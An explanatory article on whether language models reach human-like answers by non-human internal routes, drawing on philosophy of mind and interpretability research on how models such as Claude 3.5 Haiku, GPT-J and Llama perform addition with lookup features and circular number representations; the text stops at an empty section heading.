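# Non-human algorithms inside language models that give human-like answers

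## What does it mean to reach a human answer by a non-human route?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It is a neural network trained on an enormous quantity of writing, most of it by people, and its output often reads as if a person had produced it. When asked for the capital of Texas, a model gives the same answer a schoolchild would, and it usually gets simple sums right. These answers don't show the model's route, meaning the sequence of internal steps it took from the question to the answer. A pocket calculator and an accountant can reach the same total for a bill by different routes.

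For a long time this was mainly a philosophical point, because nobody could follow the steps inside a large model. Researchers can now follow some of them, and a few look nothing like the methods people learn at school. The question applies to motives as well as arithmetic. People wrote the training text because they wanted things, and a model that reproduces such text may have acquired something like those wants or may produce the same words in another way.

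### How a language model produces the next word

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. Each token in the model's vocabulary has an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. Training sets these numbers, and tokens that people use in similar ways tend to get similar lists.

Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass lists of numbers through a stack of layers. In the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", every token has a position, and every position has its own list, which is updated as it passes through the layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of layer that change the lists. Attention layers move information between positions. For each position, an attention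 layer computes how much weight to give to each earlier one, then adds in a blend of what those positions hold. This lets the last position, at "is", draw on "Dallas" and "capital". MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single position and consist of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers at its position, responds strongly or weakly depending on the result, and adds its contribution to the list.

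After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, here most likely "Austin", appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run from input to next token is called a forward pass, and the numbers the model computes during it are called activations. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, but each token of that reasoning also comes from a forward pass, which itself contains no written reasoning.

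The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, describe the cycle: the model predicts a token, the training software compares the prediction with the token that really came next, and the error flows back through the network to adjust its parameters. The usual measure of error is

loss = −log p(correct token)

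where p is the probability that the model gave to the token the human author wrote. Nothing about the route appears in that formula. A model that gets to "Austin" by recalling a sentence and a model that gets there by way of "Texas" receive the same score, provided that they give "Austin" the same probability. Training text that shows its working does reward a model for writing out the steps, yet it does not grade the computation behind each written token. Later training, in which developers adjust the model with human ratings for example, mostly grades what the model writes as well. The route is not entirely free, since the number of layers is fixed and the training procedure finds some solutions more easily than others. But the objective does not favour the human route as such.

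### Three descriptions of one calculation

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) gave the standard account of the difference between answer and route, using a supermarket cash register as his example. The most abstract level of description covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds because shopping imposes certain rules: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on splitting them into two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Those rules define addition no matter how the numbers are written.

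The next level down is the representation and the algorithm. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, as XXXVII or, in binary, as 100101, and the choice affects which tasks are easy. Powers of 10 are easier to recognize in ordinary numerals and powers of 2 in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. The usual algorithm for adding ordinary numerals is to add the rightmost digits, carry if the sum exceeds 9, and move left. The lowest level is the hardware. A child and a cash register may follow the same carrying algorithm, one with nerve cells and the other with wires. Marr also mentions a machine made of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, that plays noughts and crosses by a method that cannot lose.

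He thought these levels constrain each other only loosely, though some algorithms suit some hardware better than others. Brains have far more connections than cells, which favours parallel algorithms, while conventional circuits favour serial ones. A transformer performs a vast number of operations in parallel in each layer but has a limited number of layers in which to finish, so an algorithm that suits it may not suit a child working with a pencil.

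### What outputs can and cannot reveal

In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn also used arithmetic as his example when he argued that reproducing an intelligent performance does not explain how people manage it. Computers do arithmetic with binary operations rather than the methods taught in school. An explanation of human arithmetic must therefore match people's process as well as their results.

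Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, sets out the technical version of this distinction, which draws on Pylyshyn's work. Two procedures are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They are strongly equivalent if, in addition, each intermediate state of one corresponds to exactly one intermediate state of the other and the states follow each other in the same order. His illustration, borrowed from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, is a computer that receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One rule that fits is

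(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

and another has the same product but ends in + (2n − n). The two rules agree for every number there is. They are still different procedures, because the second takes a detour, and no quantity of outputs will ever show which one the computer follows. Flanagan was content to let both count as explanations. Buller was not, since the two rules make incompatible claims about what happens between input and output.

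A third rule returns whatever number it is given. For inputs from 1 to 5 the long product equals zero, so this rule matches the other two. At 6 it returns 6 and they return 126, a difference that a tester who stopped at 5 would miss. So some differences of route never show in the answers, but others appear only on unusual inputs, and behavioural testing is valuable because it can reveal these. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, and evidence of this kind persuaded him and his colleague Tomaso Poggio that their first algorithm for stereo vision was not the one the brain uses.

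Response times can also help show which algorithm produced an answer. In a 1966 experiment that Buller describes, Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits, then asked whether a particular digit had been on it. A search that stops when it finds the digit gives the same answer as one that always runs to the end. But people took longer with longer lists, and the digit's position made no difference, which suggests that they searched the whole list every time. That is the less efficient method, so the brain may not always use the most efficient algorithm available.

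A regular pattern in behaviour may also have little to do with how a system works. Pylyshyn imagined a sealed box that emits electrical pulses. A double pulse nearly always comes before a single one, except after one special pattern, when the order flips. The box is transmitting English in Morse code, and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box transmitted German instead, the pattern would disappear with no change to the wiring. The same caution applies to language models, since a network trained on English prose will show the habits of its writers under many possible internal designs.

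### A lookup table and an octopus

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes an extreme case of a machine that behaves like a person but works very differently. Block was criticising the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. The number of strings of sentences that can be typed in an hour is vast but finite. Block imagines programmers listing every string that makes a conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine takes the judge's first sentence, finds a listed conversation that begins with it, and types the next line. When the judge replies, it looks for a conversation that begins with all three sentences, and so on for the hour. The machine would pass the test, but Block says it has "the intelligence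 of a toaster" and that any wit it shows is the programmers'.

No one could build this machine, but Block only needs it to be possible in principle. Hanoch Ben-Yami objected in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, the example doesn't prove that intelligence depends on processing. It still shows that a machine could give human-sounding replies for an hour through a process no human uses, which is the point that matters for language models.

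Block accepted that a system with unfamiliar processing could still have a mind. He imagined Martians who trade with people, write for their journals and enjoy their films, but whose psychology is based on quite different engineering. He thought it would be chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent for that reason. He claimed only that at least one kind of processing, lookup, rules out intelligence.

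Multiple realizability is the idea that different machinery can produce the same kind of mental state. Hilary Putnam argued for it in *The Nature of Mental States* by considering different animals. If pain were one particular physical and chemical state of the brain, then mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be capable of that state. Putnam found it more plausible that pain is a functional state, defined by its relations to sensory inputs, other states and behaviour, without reference to neurons. On this view, a creature that can feel pain needs, among other things, something like a preference function, a ranking of outcomes that places signals of bodily damage very low.

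There are good replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts one from David Lewis, who compared pain to a winning lottery number. Each week has only one winning number, and likewise each type of nervous system may have only one physical state for pain. Jaegwon Kim defended a similar view, and other critics doubt that the machinery behind mental states varies as much as Putnam supposed. Lewis's and Kim's replies limit what follows about whether mind and brain are identical, but they still allow that an octopus and a person can both be in pain.

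The octopus argument, however, is about the same organisation in two different materials. A language model that follows a different algorithm from people differs in the organisation itself. In 1988 Putnam extended the idea, arguing that systems in different computational states can share a mental state, and he used this claim against his own earlier theory. Someone defending the view that language models have human-like minds would need something like this stronger claim, unless the models' algorithms turn out to match people's.

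Putnam noted that similar behaviour is at least some evidence of similar organisation, and much weaker evidence of similar physical details. If an octopus hunts after going without food, it is reasonable to infer that it has something like hunger. This kind of inference is weaker for a language model, because developers trained the model to match what people write, and that alone could explain the resemblance. Mahowald and colleagues identify a related fallacy, assuming that whatever is good at language must also be good at thinking.

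### Testing a route by intervention

Language models allow an experiment that psychologists can rarely perform on people. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt and records the activations in part of the network. The researcher then runs a second prompt, replaces the activations in that part with the recorded ones, and lets the forward pass finish. If the answer changes to fit the first prompt, the patched activations helped cause it. If the answer stays the same, those activations may have had no effect, or another part of the network may have supplied the same information. Observing that some activity accompanies an answer doesn't show that the activity helped cause it, since a network can represent a fact without using it.

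Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied a version of the technique to the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They wanted to know whether the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or retrieves the answer from a similar sentence it had memorised. Single neurons are often involved in several unrelated computations, so the team trained a substitute network that uses 30 million features in place of neurons. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that represents something, such as the state of Texas.

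The team replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the same sentence to get a set of California features. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those that push the model towards naming a capital, as expected if the model works in two steps. The team also found shortcut reasoning alongside the two steps, so the memorisation hypothesis was partly right.

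The method gave the team satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases that worked. The substitute network reproduces the original imperfectly, and it takes the attention patterns as given without explaining them. Some of an intervention's effects on other features follow automatically from how the researchers set it up, so they put most trust in changes to the model's actual output, such as the switch to "Sacramento". That switch is good evidence that a Texas step helps produce the model's original answer, but it doesn't show how often the model reasons this way.

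### Three yardsticks for "non-human"

To call a route non-human, we have to say which human process it differs from. The easiest comparison is with the method taught in school, because textbooks spell it out. But using the school method is a poor test of whether a route is human, since a cash register can add by carrying digits, while a person might add 98 and 47 by adding 100 and 47 and then subtracting 2.

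A comparison with what people do in their heads is fairer but harder to make. Psychologists have to infer mental methods from response times and errors, as Sternberg did, and different people may solve the same problem in different ways.

The last comparison is with the brain. Mahowald and colleagues report that the brain's language network responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all language, can still solve arithmetic problems. A language model uses the same stack of layers, first trained to predict text, for both sentences and arithmetic. In this respect it already looks unlike a person, although parts of the stack might specialise much as parts of the brain do.

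A model's method can therefore be human-like by one comparison but not by another. When researchers find that a model adds by combining a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit, they have shown that its method differs from the one taught in school. They need evidence about people to tell whether it also differs from mental arithmetic or from what the brain does.

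## How does a language model add two numbers in one pass?

Children learn to add 36 and 59 from the right. Six and nine make 15, so they write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9. Each step depends on the one before. A language model that answers immediately must reach 95 in a single forward pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the Dallas experiment, runs calculations in parallel during that pass. One gives the rough size of the sum, another gives its last digit, and the model combines them near the end.

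The evidence comes from Lindsey and colleagues and from the companion paper on their method, *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025).

### Tracing a single calculation

In the team's substitute network for Claude 3.5 Haiku, each feature takes the list of numbers at one layer as input and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The team trained the network to reproduce the output of the original MLP layers while keeping as few features active as possible. On average, about 235 of the 30 million features are active at each token, few enough for a researcher to look through.

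To study one prompt, the team adds back whatever the features failed to reproduce. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but with them the substitute gives exactly the model's output on that prompt. It is then simple to calculate how much one feature affects another:

influence of A on B = activation of A × weight from A to B

The influences on B add up, and B becomes active if the total passes a threshold. An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences. Arrows run from the prompt's tokens at the bottom, through the active features, to the possible answers at the top. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes those that matter least to the answer. This typically cuts the number of points in the graph by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

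A graph made this way describes the substitute model, so the team treats it as a hypothesis and tests it in the real model, as they did with the Dallas prompt.

### Reading a feature from 10,000 sums

In arithmetic, unlike most subjects, researchers can check what a feature responds to on every relevant input. The team gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each feature, they drew an operand plot, a grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other. The colour of each cell shows how active the feature is at the equals sign of that sum.

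A feature that responds to sums of exactly 95 produces a diagonal line of active cells, which includes 36 + 59, 37 + 58 and 38 + 57. A feature for sums that end in 5 produces parallel diagonals ten cells apart. A feature that responds only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 produces a regular grid of dots. Features for rough size produce broad patches or bands.

The team used these plots to correct some of its own mistakes. One feature is specific to 6 plus 9 and plays no part in 7 + 8, which also ends in 5. When the team looked only at ordinary text, it mistook this feature for a general "ends in 5" feature, because a 5 so often came next.

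### Adding 36 and 59

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". Early features pick out several properties of each number, including its last digit and its approximate size. Attention layers bring this information to the equals sign, where the model produces the answer.

On the rough pathway, a feature for adding a number near 57 helps activate one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. That second feature then activates a feature for sums near 92. The labels are approximate, so they don't match 59 and 95 exactly.

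The last-digit pathway is more precise. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds the feature for 6 plus 9, which activates features for sums that end in 5. Ameisen and colleagues identify a third pathway, of intermediate precision, that helps narrow down the size of the sum. Late in the network, the pathways together activate features for sums that end in 95, and the model answers 95. Almost none of the features represent the full solution before the last few layers.

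The team calls features such as 6 plus 9 lookup-table features, since they connect a particular pair of inputs to a result, like an entry in the addition table that many people memorise. There is a mathematical reason for the model to have some intermediate step of this kind. Before the threshold, a feature's total input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Suppose that a feature received its input directly from the two numbers and responded to every sum of 5. Both of these totals would have to pass the threshold:

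first(1) + second(4)

first(2) + second(3)

Suppose a feature adds a fixed amount for each input number and responds when the total is above a threshold. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four amounts make up both pairs of totals. It would then respond to a sum of 4 or 6 as well as 5. A general feature for a sum therefore needs at least two steps. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, lookup features respond to particular pairs, and later features combine their outputs. For example, the features for numbers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 plus 9, 7 plus 8 and so on.

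### What happens to the carried 1

In any ten consecutive whole numbers, each last digit appears exactly once. If the rough pathway narrows the sum to a number from 88 to 97, and the other pathway determines that it ends in 5, the sum must be 95.

The estimate has to be quite good for this to work. If the model only represented one number as being in the thirties and the other in the fifties, the sum could be anything from 80 to 98, and both 85 and 95 end in the correct digit, 5. The school method resolves this by carrying the 1. The model instead uses a finer estimate of the whole sum, which already includes what the 6 and the 9 contribute, so it needs no separate step to establish that 6 + 9 is more than 9. But a bad estimate could make the answer wrong by exactly ten. For example, an estimated range of 80 to 89 would give 85 instead of 95.

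Claude 3.5 Haiku got all the two-digit sums right. A smaller, 18-layer research model had similar but less precise features and scored 98.6%. Ameisen and colleagues think the lower precision may explain the difference. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1.

### Breaking one pathway at a time

If the pathways are separate, it should be possible to damage one and leave the other working. The team tested this by reversing the sign of selected features' activations in the real model. Reversing the features for the final 6 of 36 suppressed the whole last-digit pathway but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9.

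In the opposite test, reversing the features for the approximate size of the two numbers also had the expected result. It suppressed the rough pathway and did not affect the last-digit pathway. When the team reversed the lookup features for 6 plus 9, the model's predictions spread over about five numbers, as one might expect if it still had an estimate but had lost the exact last digit.

The experiments are strong evidence that the model handles size and last digit separately, but they don't give an exact rule for how it combines them. Reversing the features for the final 9 of 59 produced 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The answer of 98 also shows that the range from 88 to 97 is a simplification, since a strict range and a last digit of 8 would have given 88. The real estimate has no sharp cutoffs, and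 some of the signals for size seem to favour the nineties specifically.

### The same feature in tables and citations

The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict the minute a period ends. The earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes and this one began at minute 6, so 45 is a sensible prediction. They also found it active in a business table where a column of costs rises from $26,880 to $35,820.

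The feature also appears in academic citations. One text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to supply the year. The first volume dates from 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, or 1995 for volume 36. The attribution graph for this prediction contains five features the team recognised from plain sums. It also contains one group of features for journals founded around 1960 and another for journals founded in years that end in 0, so the model again has both a rough value and an exact last digit.

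The team again checked the real model by replacing the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Most of the lookup feature's effect passed through the later features for the sum, as in the arithmetic prompt. So the model uses the same component to add two numbers in a calculation and to predict a journal article's year. It remains unexplained how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition and how it identifies which numbers to add.

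Sometimes the sum is only a step towards the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues the line of code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. In the attribution graph, the features for 4 plus 5 push the model towards writing 9, which would be wrong. Other features respond to the type of expression, and when these are active, the 4-plus-5 features also activate a part of the circuit that uses 9 as an intermediate result. Lindsey and colleagues say this graph suggests a general strategy for reusing circuits, which is a more cautious claim than the one the citation experiment supports.

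### Repeats and corrections in open models

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later looked for the same calculation in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model that anyone can download and inspect. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they used the same 10,000 pairs of numbers. They traced influence through the model's own neurons, so their results can't be a side effect of a substitute network. For each last digit from 0 to 9, they found at least one neuron whose influence on the answer reliably distinguished sums ending in that digit from all others. As a check, they also searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers. The results were close to chance for 3, 7 and 9, which have no special role in decimal numbers.

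The neurons for the tens digit were noisier, and Arora and colleagues suggest they may follow the approximate size of the sum instead, which would match the rough pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their search covered properties of the sum but not particular pairs of inputs, so it supports the last-digit pathway but doesn't confirm the lookup step.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found more evidence of reuse in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*. They compared bare sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models, and found a small set of neurons that mattered in all three formats. They then took problems that a model had solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Because the copied activations came from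 a run that already had the right answer, the experiment is better evidence that the formats share neurons than of why the failures happened.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving round a cycle of twelve months. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from this question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. Copying activations from 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to produce February. The model had often computed the correct sum even when it named the wrong month, as with twenty months after October. In 63% of such tests, the copied activations produced the correct sum.

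The model adds in one layer, where 28 neurons handle plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. These neurons form groups, each handling a different repeating code for numbers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests that a network's limited number of parameters creates pressure in training to reuse them for related tasks. These Llama models and Claude 3.5 Haiku all date from 2024, so the new studies extend the finding to open models but not to the much stronger models of 2026.

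The lookup features are the part of the original account most open to doubt. In a joint review with researchers from Google DeepMind and other groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that substitute networks of this kind can "shatter" a smooth arrangement of numbers. One general operation may appear in the graph as many separate table entries. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, produced a related error on purpose. He trained a substitute to imitate a tiny network that calculates absolute values, using data that repeated one input many times. The substitute developed a special feature for that input, although the original network had none.

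The threshold argument shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku must have some step between the two numbers and the general features for their sum. The change from 1995 to 1998 shows that the lookup features correspond to something with real effects. But the model could produce those effects through a more general operation, without storing 6 plus 9 as a separate fact.

The absence of a carry is probably not a limit of transformers in general. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned multiplication and developed an explicit representation of the carry when the problems were suitably formatted. When it multiplies two four-digit numbers, its activations at the spaces in the text lie along a ring, and problems with a wider variety of carries cover more of the ring. According to the paper, large pretrained models differ because their training data never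 required them to carry systematically.

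## Why do models represent numbers with waves, and how do waves add?

Many language models place each number on several circles at once, so they can add two numbers by adding their angles. This lets a model treat 36 and 96 as alike when finding the last digit of a sum, but keep them far apart when estimating the sum's size.

### Adding by turning a dial

Picture a dial with ten evenly spaced marks, from 0 to 9. Counting round it, 10 lands on the 0 mark again, 11 on the 1 and 36 on the 6. The number of steps in a full turn is the circle's period, T, and a number n sits at

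angle = 360° × n ÷ T

Mathematicians usually write this as 2πn/T, because they measure a full turn as 2π.

With T = 10, each step is 36°. The number 36 comes to 1,296°, which is three full turns and 216°, and 59 comes to 2,124°, which is five full turns and 324°. Adding the two leftover angles gives 540°, or one full turn and 180°. The mark at 180° is 5, so the sum ends in 5. Adding the final digits, 6 and 9, takes the dial past its starting point, but it keeps turning, so there is nothing to carry.

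The same sum works on circles with other periods:

| Period | One step | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36° | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | ends in 95 |

A network can hold a position on a circle as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. As n counts upwards, each coordinate rises and falls in a wave that repeats every T numbers. This is a Fourier feature, named after Joseph Fourier, who built complicated curves out of simple waves. To add angles using only their coordinates, one needs two identities from trigonometry:

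cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

On the circle of ten, 36 has the coordinates (−0.81, −0.59) and 59 has (0.81, −0.59). The identities give −1 for the cosine of the sum and 0 for the sine, which is the point at 180°. They multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, which is awkward for a neural network because most of its operations are weighted sums.

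The network must then turn positions back into an answer. It can score each candidate c by how close it lies to the sum on every circle:

score(c) = total, over all periods T, of cos(360° × (a + b − c) ÷ T)

Each cosine is 1 if the candidate is in exactly the right place and −1 if it is on the opposite side. If all four periods count equally, the scores for 36 + 59 are:

| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Score |
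|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
| 90 or 100 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The circle of 100 could in principle identify 95 on its own, but it gives 94 almost the same score, so a little noise would be enough to confuse the two. The short periods separate neighbouring numbers sharply, but 85 and 105 match 95 perfectly on three of the circles, so a network that adds in this way should be prone to errors of exactly ten.

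### The Clock and the Pizza

The idea comes from a network that only did addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 makes 7. They showed it 30% of the possible pairs. The network soon memorised these, but it started getting the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

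They examined its weights and found that its embeddings placed the numbers on circles. The later parts of the network used five of these circles, and the spacing between consecutive numbers differed from circle to circle. The network combined the two inputs into a position for their sum and scored the candidates with cosines, as in the formula above. Five such cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its outputs. Removing the frequencies of these five cosines reduced the network to guessing, while removing all other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

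Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*, because it adds numbers the way people work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. They also described a rival, the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points. The average lands inside the circle, like a piece of topping on a pizza. On a clock face, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both make 8, and the midpoint of either pair lies on the line through 4 and the centre. 9 + 11 also makes 8, and its midpoint lies on the same line, on the other side of the centre. So the network only needs to work out which line the midpoint is on. This takes an operation like an absolute value, which is easier for a network than multiplication.

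The Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. Both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 average to the centre of the clock, though their sums are different. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one need not be opposite on another. One network that Zhong and colleagues trained on addition modulo 59 got 32.8% of sums right using only one of its circles, and 91.4% using three. The researchers found the Pizza in networks with fixed attention weights and the Clock in networks that could learn them.

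That contrast has not held up well. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined whole groups of neurons in the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The supposed Clock network had the same disc of averaged points as the Pizza network. They concluded that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in networks of this kind. Both groups agree that the networks put numbers on circles but disagree about how the networks combine two points. So when researchers say that a language model uses "the Clock", it is safer to conclude that its angles add up correctly than that it adds them with a particular operation.

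### Long waves for size, short waves for remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that a language model uses circles for ordinary addition, even though ordinary addition doesn't wrap round. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, they further trained GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model, on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of new sums right. They then converted the activations at intermediate layers into predictions. Between layers 20 and 30, these predictions were often wrong, but within ten of the right answer.

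When the model added 15 and 93, some parts of it promoted every number near 108. Others promoted numbers with the right remainder. For example, one MLP layer promoted all even numbers. The parts that approximated the answer used low-frequency waves, which have long periods, while the parts that handled remainders used high-frequency waves, with periods around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. This split closely resembles the rough and last-digit pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

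To test whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of its layers, with the dividing line at a period of about ten. The model's accuracy became:

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 but still get the last digit right. It missed by less than 6 when it lacked short waves in the attention layers. These errors are also good evidence that the two kinds of wave play different roles, at least in a model that has had extra training on addition.

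Zhou and colleagues couldn't inspect the activations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they examined the models' mistakes. Every wrong answer they collected was off by a multiple of ten. The score table above predicts this pattern, so the errors are consistent with waves. They don't prove that the models use waves, because any method that calculates the last digit separately and estimates the rest would produce the same pattern.

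### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed an explicit formula in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested three models, without extra training, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

A spiral staircase with ten steps to each turn gives an idea of the shape they found. Steps 6, 16 and 26 lie directly above one another, so the direction shows the last digit and the height shows the size. This shape is a helix, a circle combined with a straight line. The models' version has one line and four circles:

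helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The brackets hold nine quantities, one for the line and two for each circle. C is a table of weights, fitted separately at each layer, that converts these quantities into the model's activations. In GPT-J, an activation at one position is a list of 4,096 numbers, so describing it with nine is a drastic simplification.

A formula can fit a model's activations well and still leave out what the model uses, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their helix formula by patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number with the one the formula gives for the right number. They measured how much this raised the right answer's score, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. At the best layer for each method, the helix raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for copying in the true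 activation. The circles alone raised it by 6.83. A standard statistical summary, the nine directions in which the activations vary most, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09.

The formula also passed some tests meant to catch a lucky fit. It still beat the statistical summary on numbers not used to fit it, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. Removing the helix from GPT-J's activations did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

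For most sums below 100, the line contributes little beyond the circles, and it would be a poor basis for addition by itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a straight line fit GPT-J's numbers almost perfectly, but adding positions along that line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got over 80% right. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the circles protect the answer against noise, and they cite the repeating codes of the brain's grid cells as a possible parallel. They also compare the circles with decimal digits, which give exact answers when added, unlike a slide rule, which represents numbers as lengths and gives approximate answers.

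### Four steps in GPT-J

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds a and b as follows:

1. It represents each number as a helix, at that number's own position in the prompt.
2. A few attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, copy both helices to the last position. Most of them are in layers 9 to 14.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine the two into a helix for a + b, with some help from attention.
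4. MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few more heads read that helix and raise the score of the answer.

The evidence for the copying step is that patching just 20 of the model's 448 heads had over 80% of the effect of patching them all, and 11 of those 20 mainly move the input numbers. To test the later steps, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced activations at the last position with a helix for the sum. At some layers, this nine-term helix worked better than a statistical summary with 27 terms. They also found that the inputs to the most important neurons relate mainly to a and b before layer 19 and mainly to a + b after it.

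The researchers could see two helices go in and a third come out, but they couldn't isolate the operation that combines them. They suspect it uses trigonometric identities, and acknowledge that the Pizza shows how many ways a network could do this. So "the Clock" is a hypothesis about step 3, and the evidence for the input and output helices is much stronger.

When GPT-J gave a wrong sum, its answer was ten too low 45.7% of the time and ten too high 27.9% of the time. A pupil who makes such an error has usually forgotten to carry. If GPT-J had the same problem, answers that are ten too low should be especially common when the last digits add up to ten or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency of this kind. GPT-J more likely goes wrong when it reads the answer off the helix, because its late neurons raise the scores of numbers at regular intervals, with a large boost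 for those ten away from the answer. The final scores also tend to be slightly higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why low answers outnumber high ones.

These sums involve only numbers that fit in a single token. Adding longer numbers involves carrying in some form. *Close enough?* (2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues on ten-digit addition, where errors tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits.

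The helix works less well outside addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the patching test on five other tasks. The helix did better than the nine-direction summary at subtracting 23 and at telling odd from even. It did worse at dividing by 5 without a remainder (4.55 against 5.24), multiplying by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65) and solving x − a = 0 (4.56 against 4.77). The model can solve that equation by repeating the number it has just read, so even repeating a number seems to use something the helix leaves out.

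### How Llama combines two numbers

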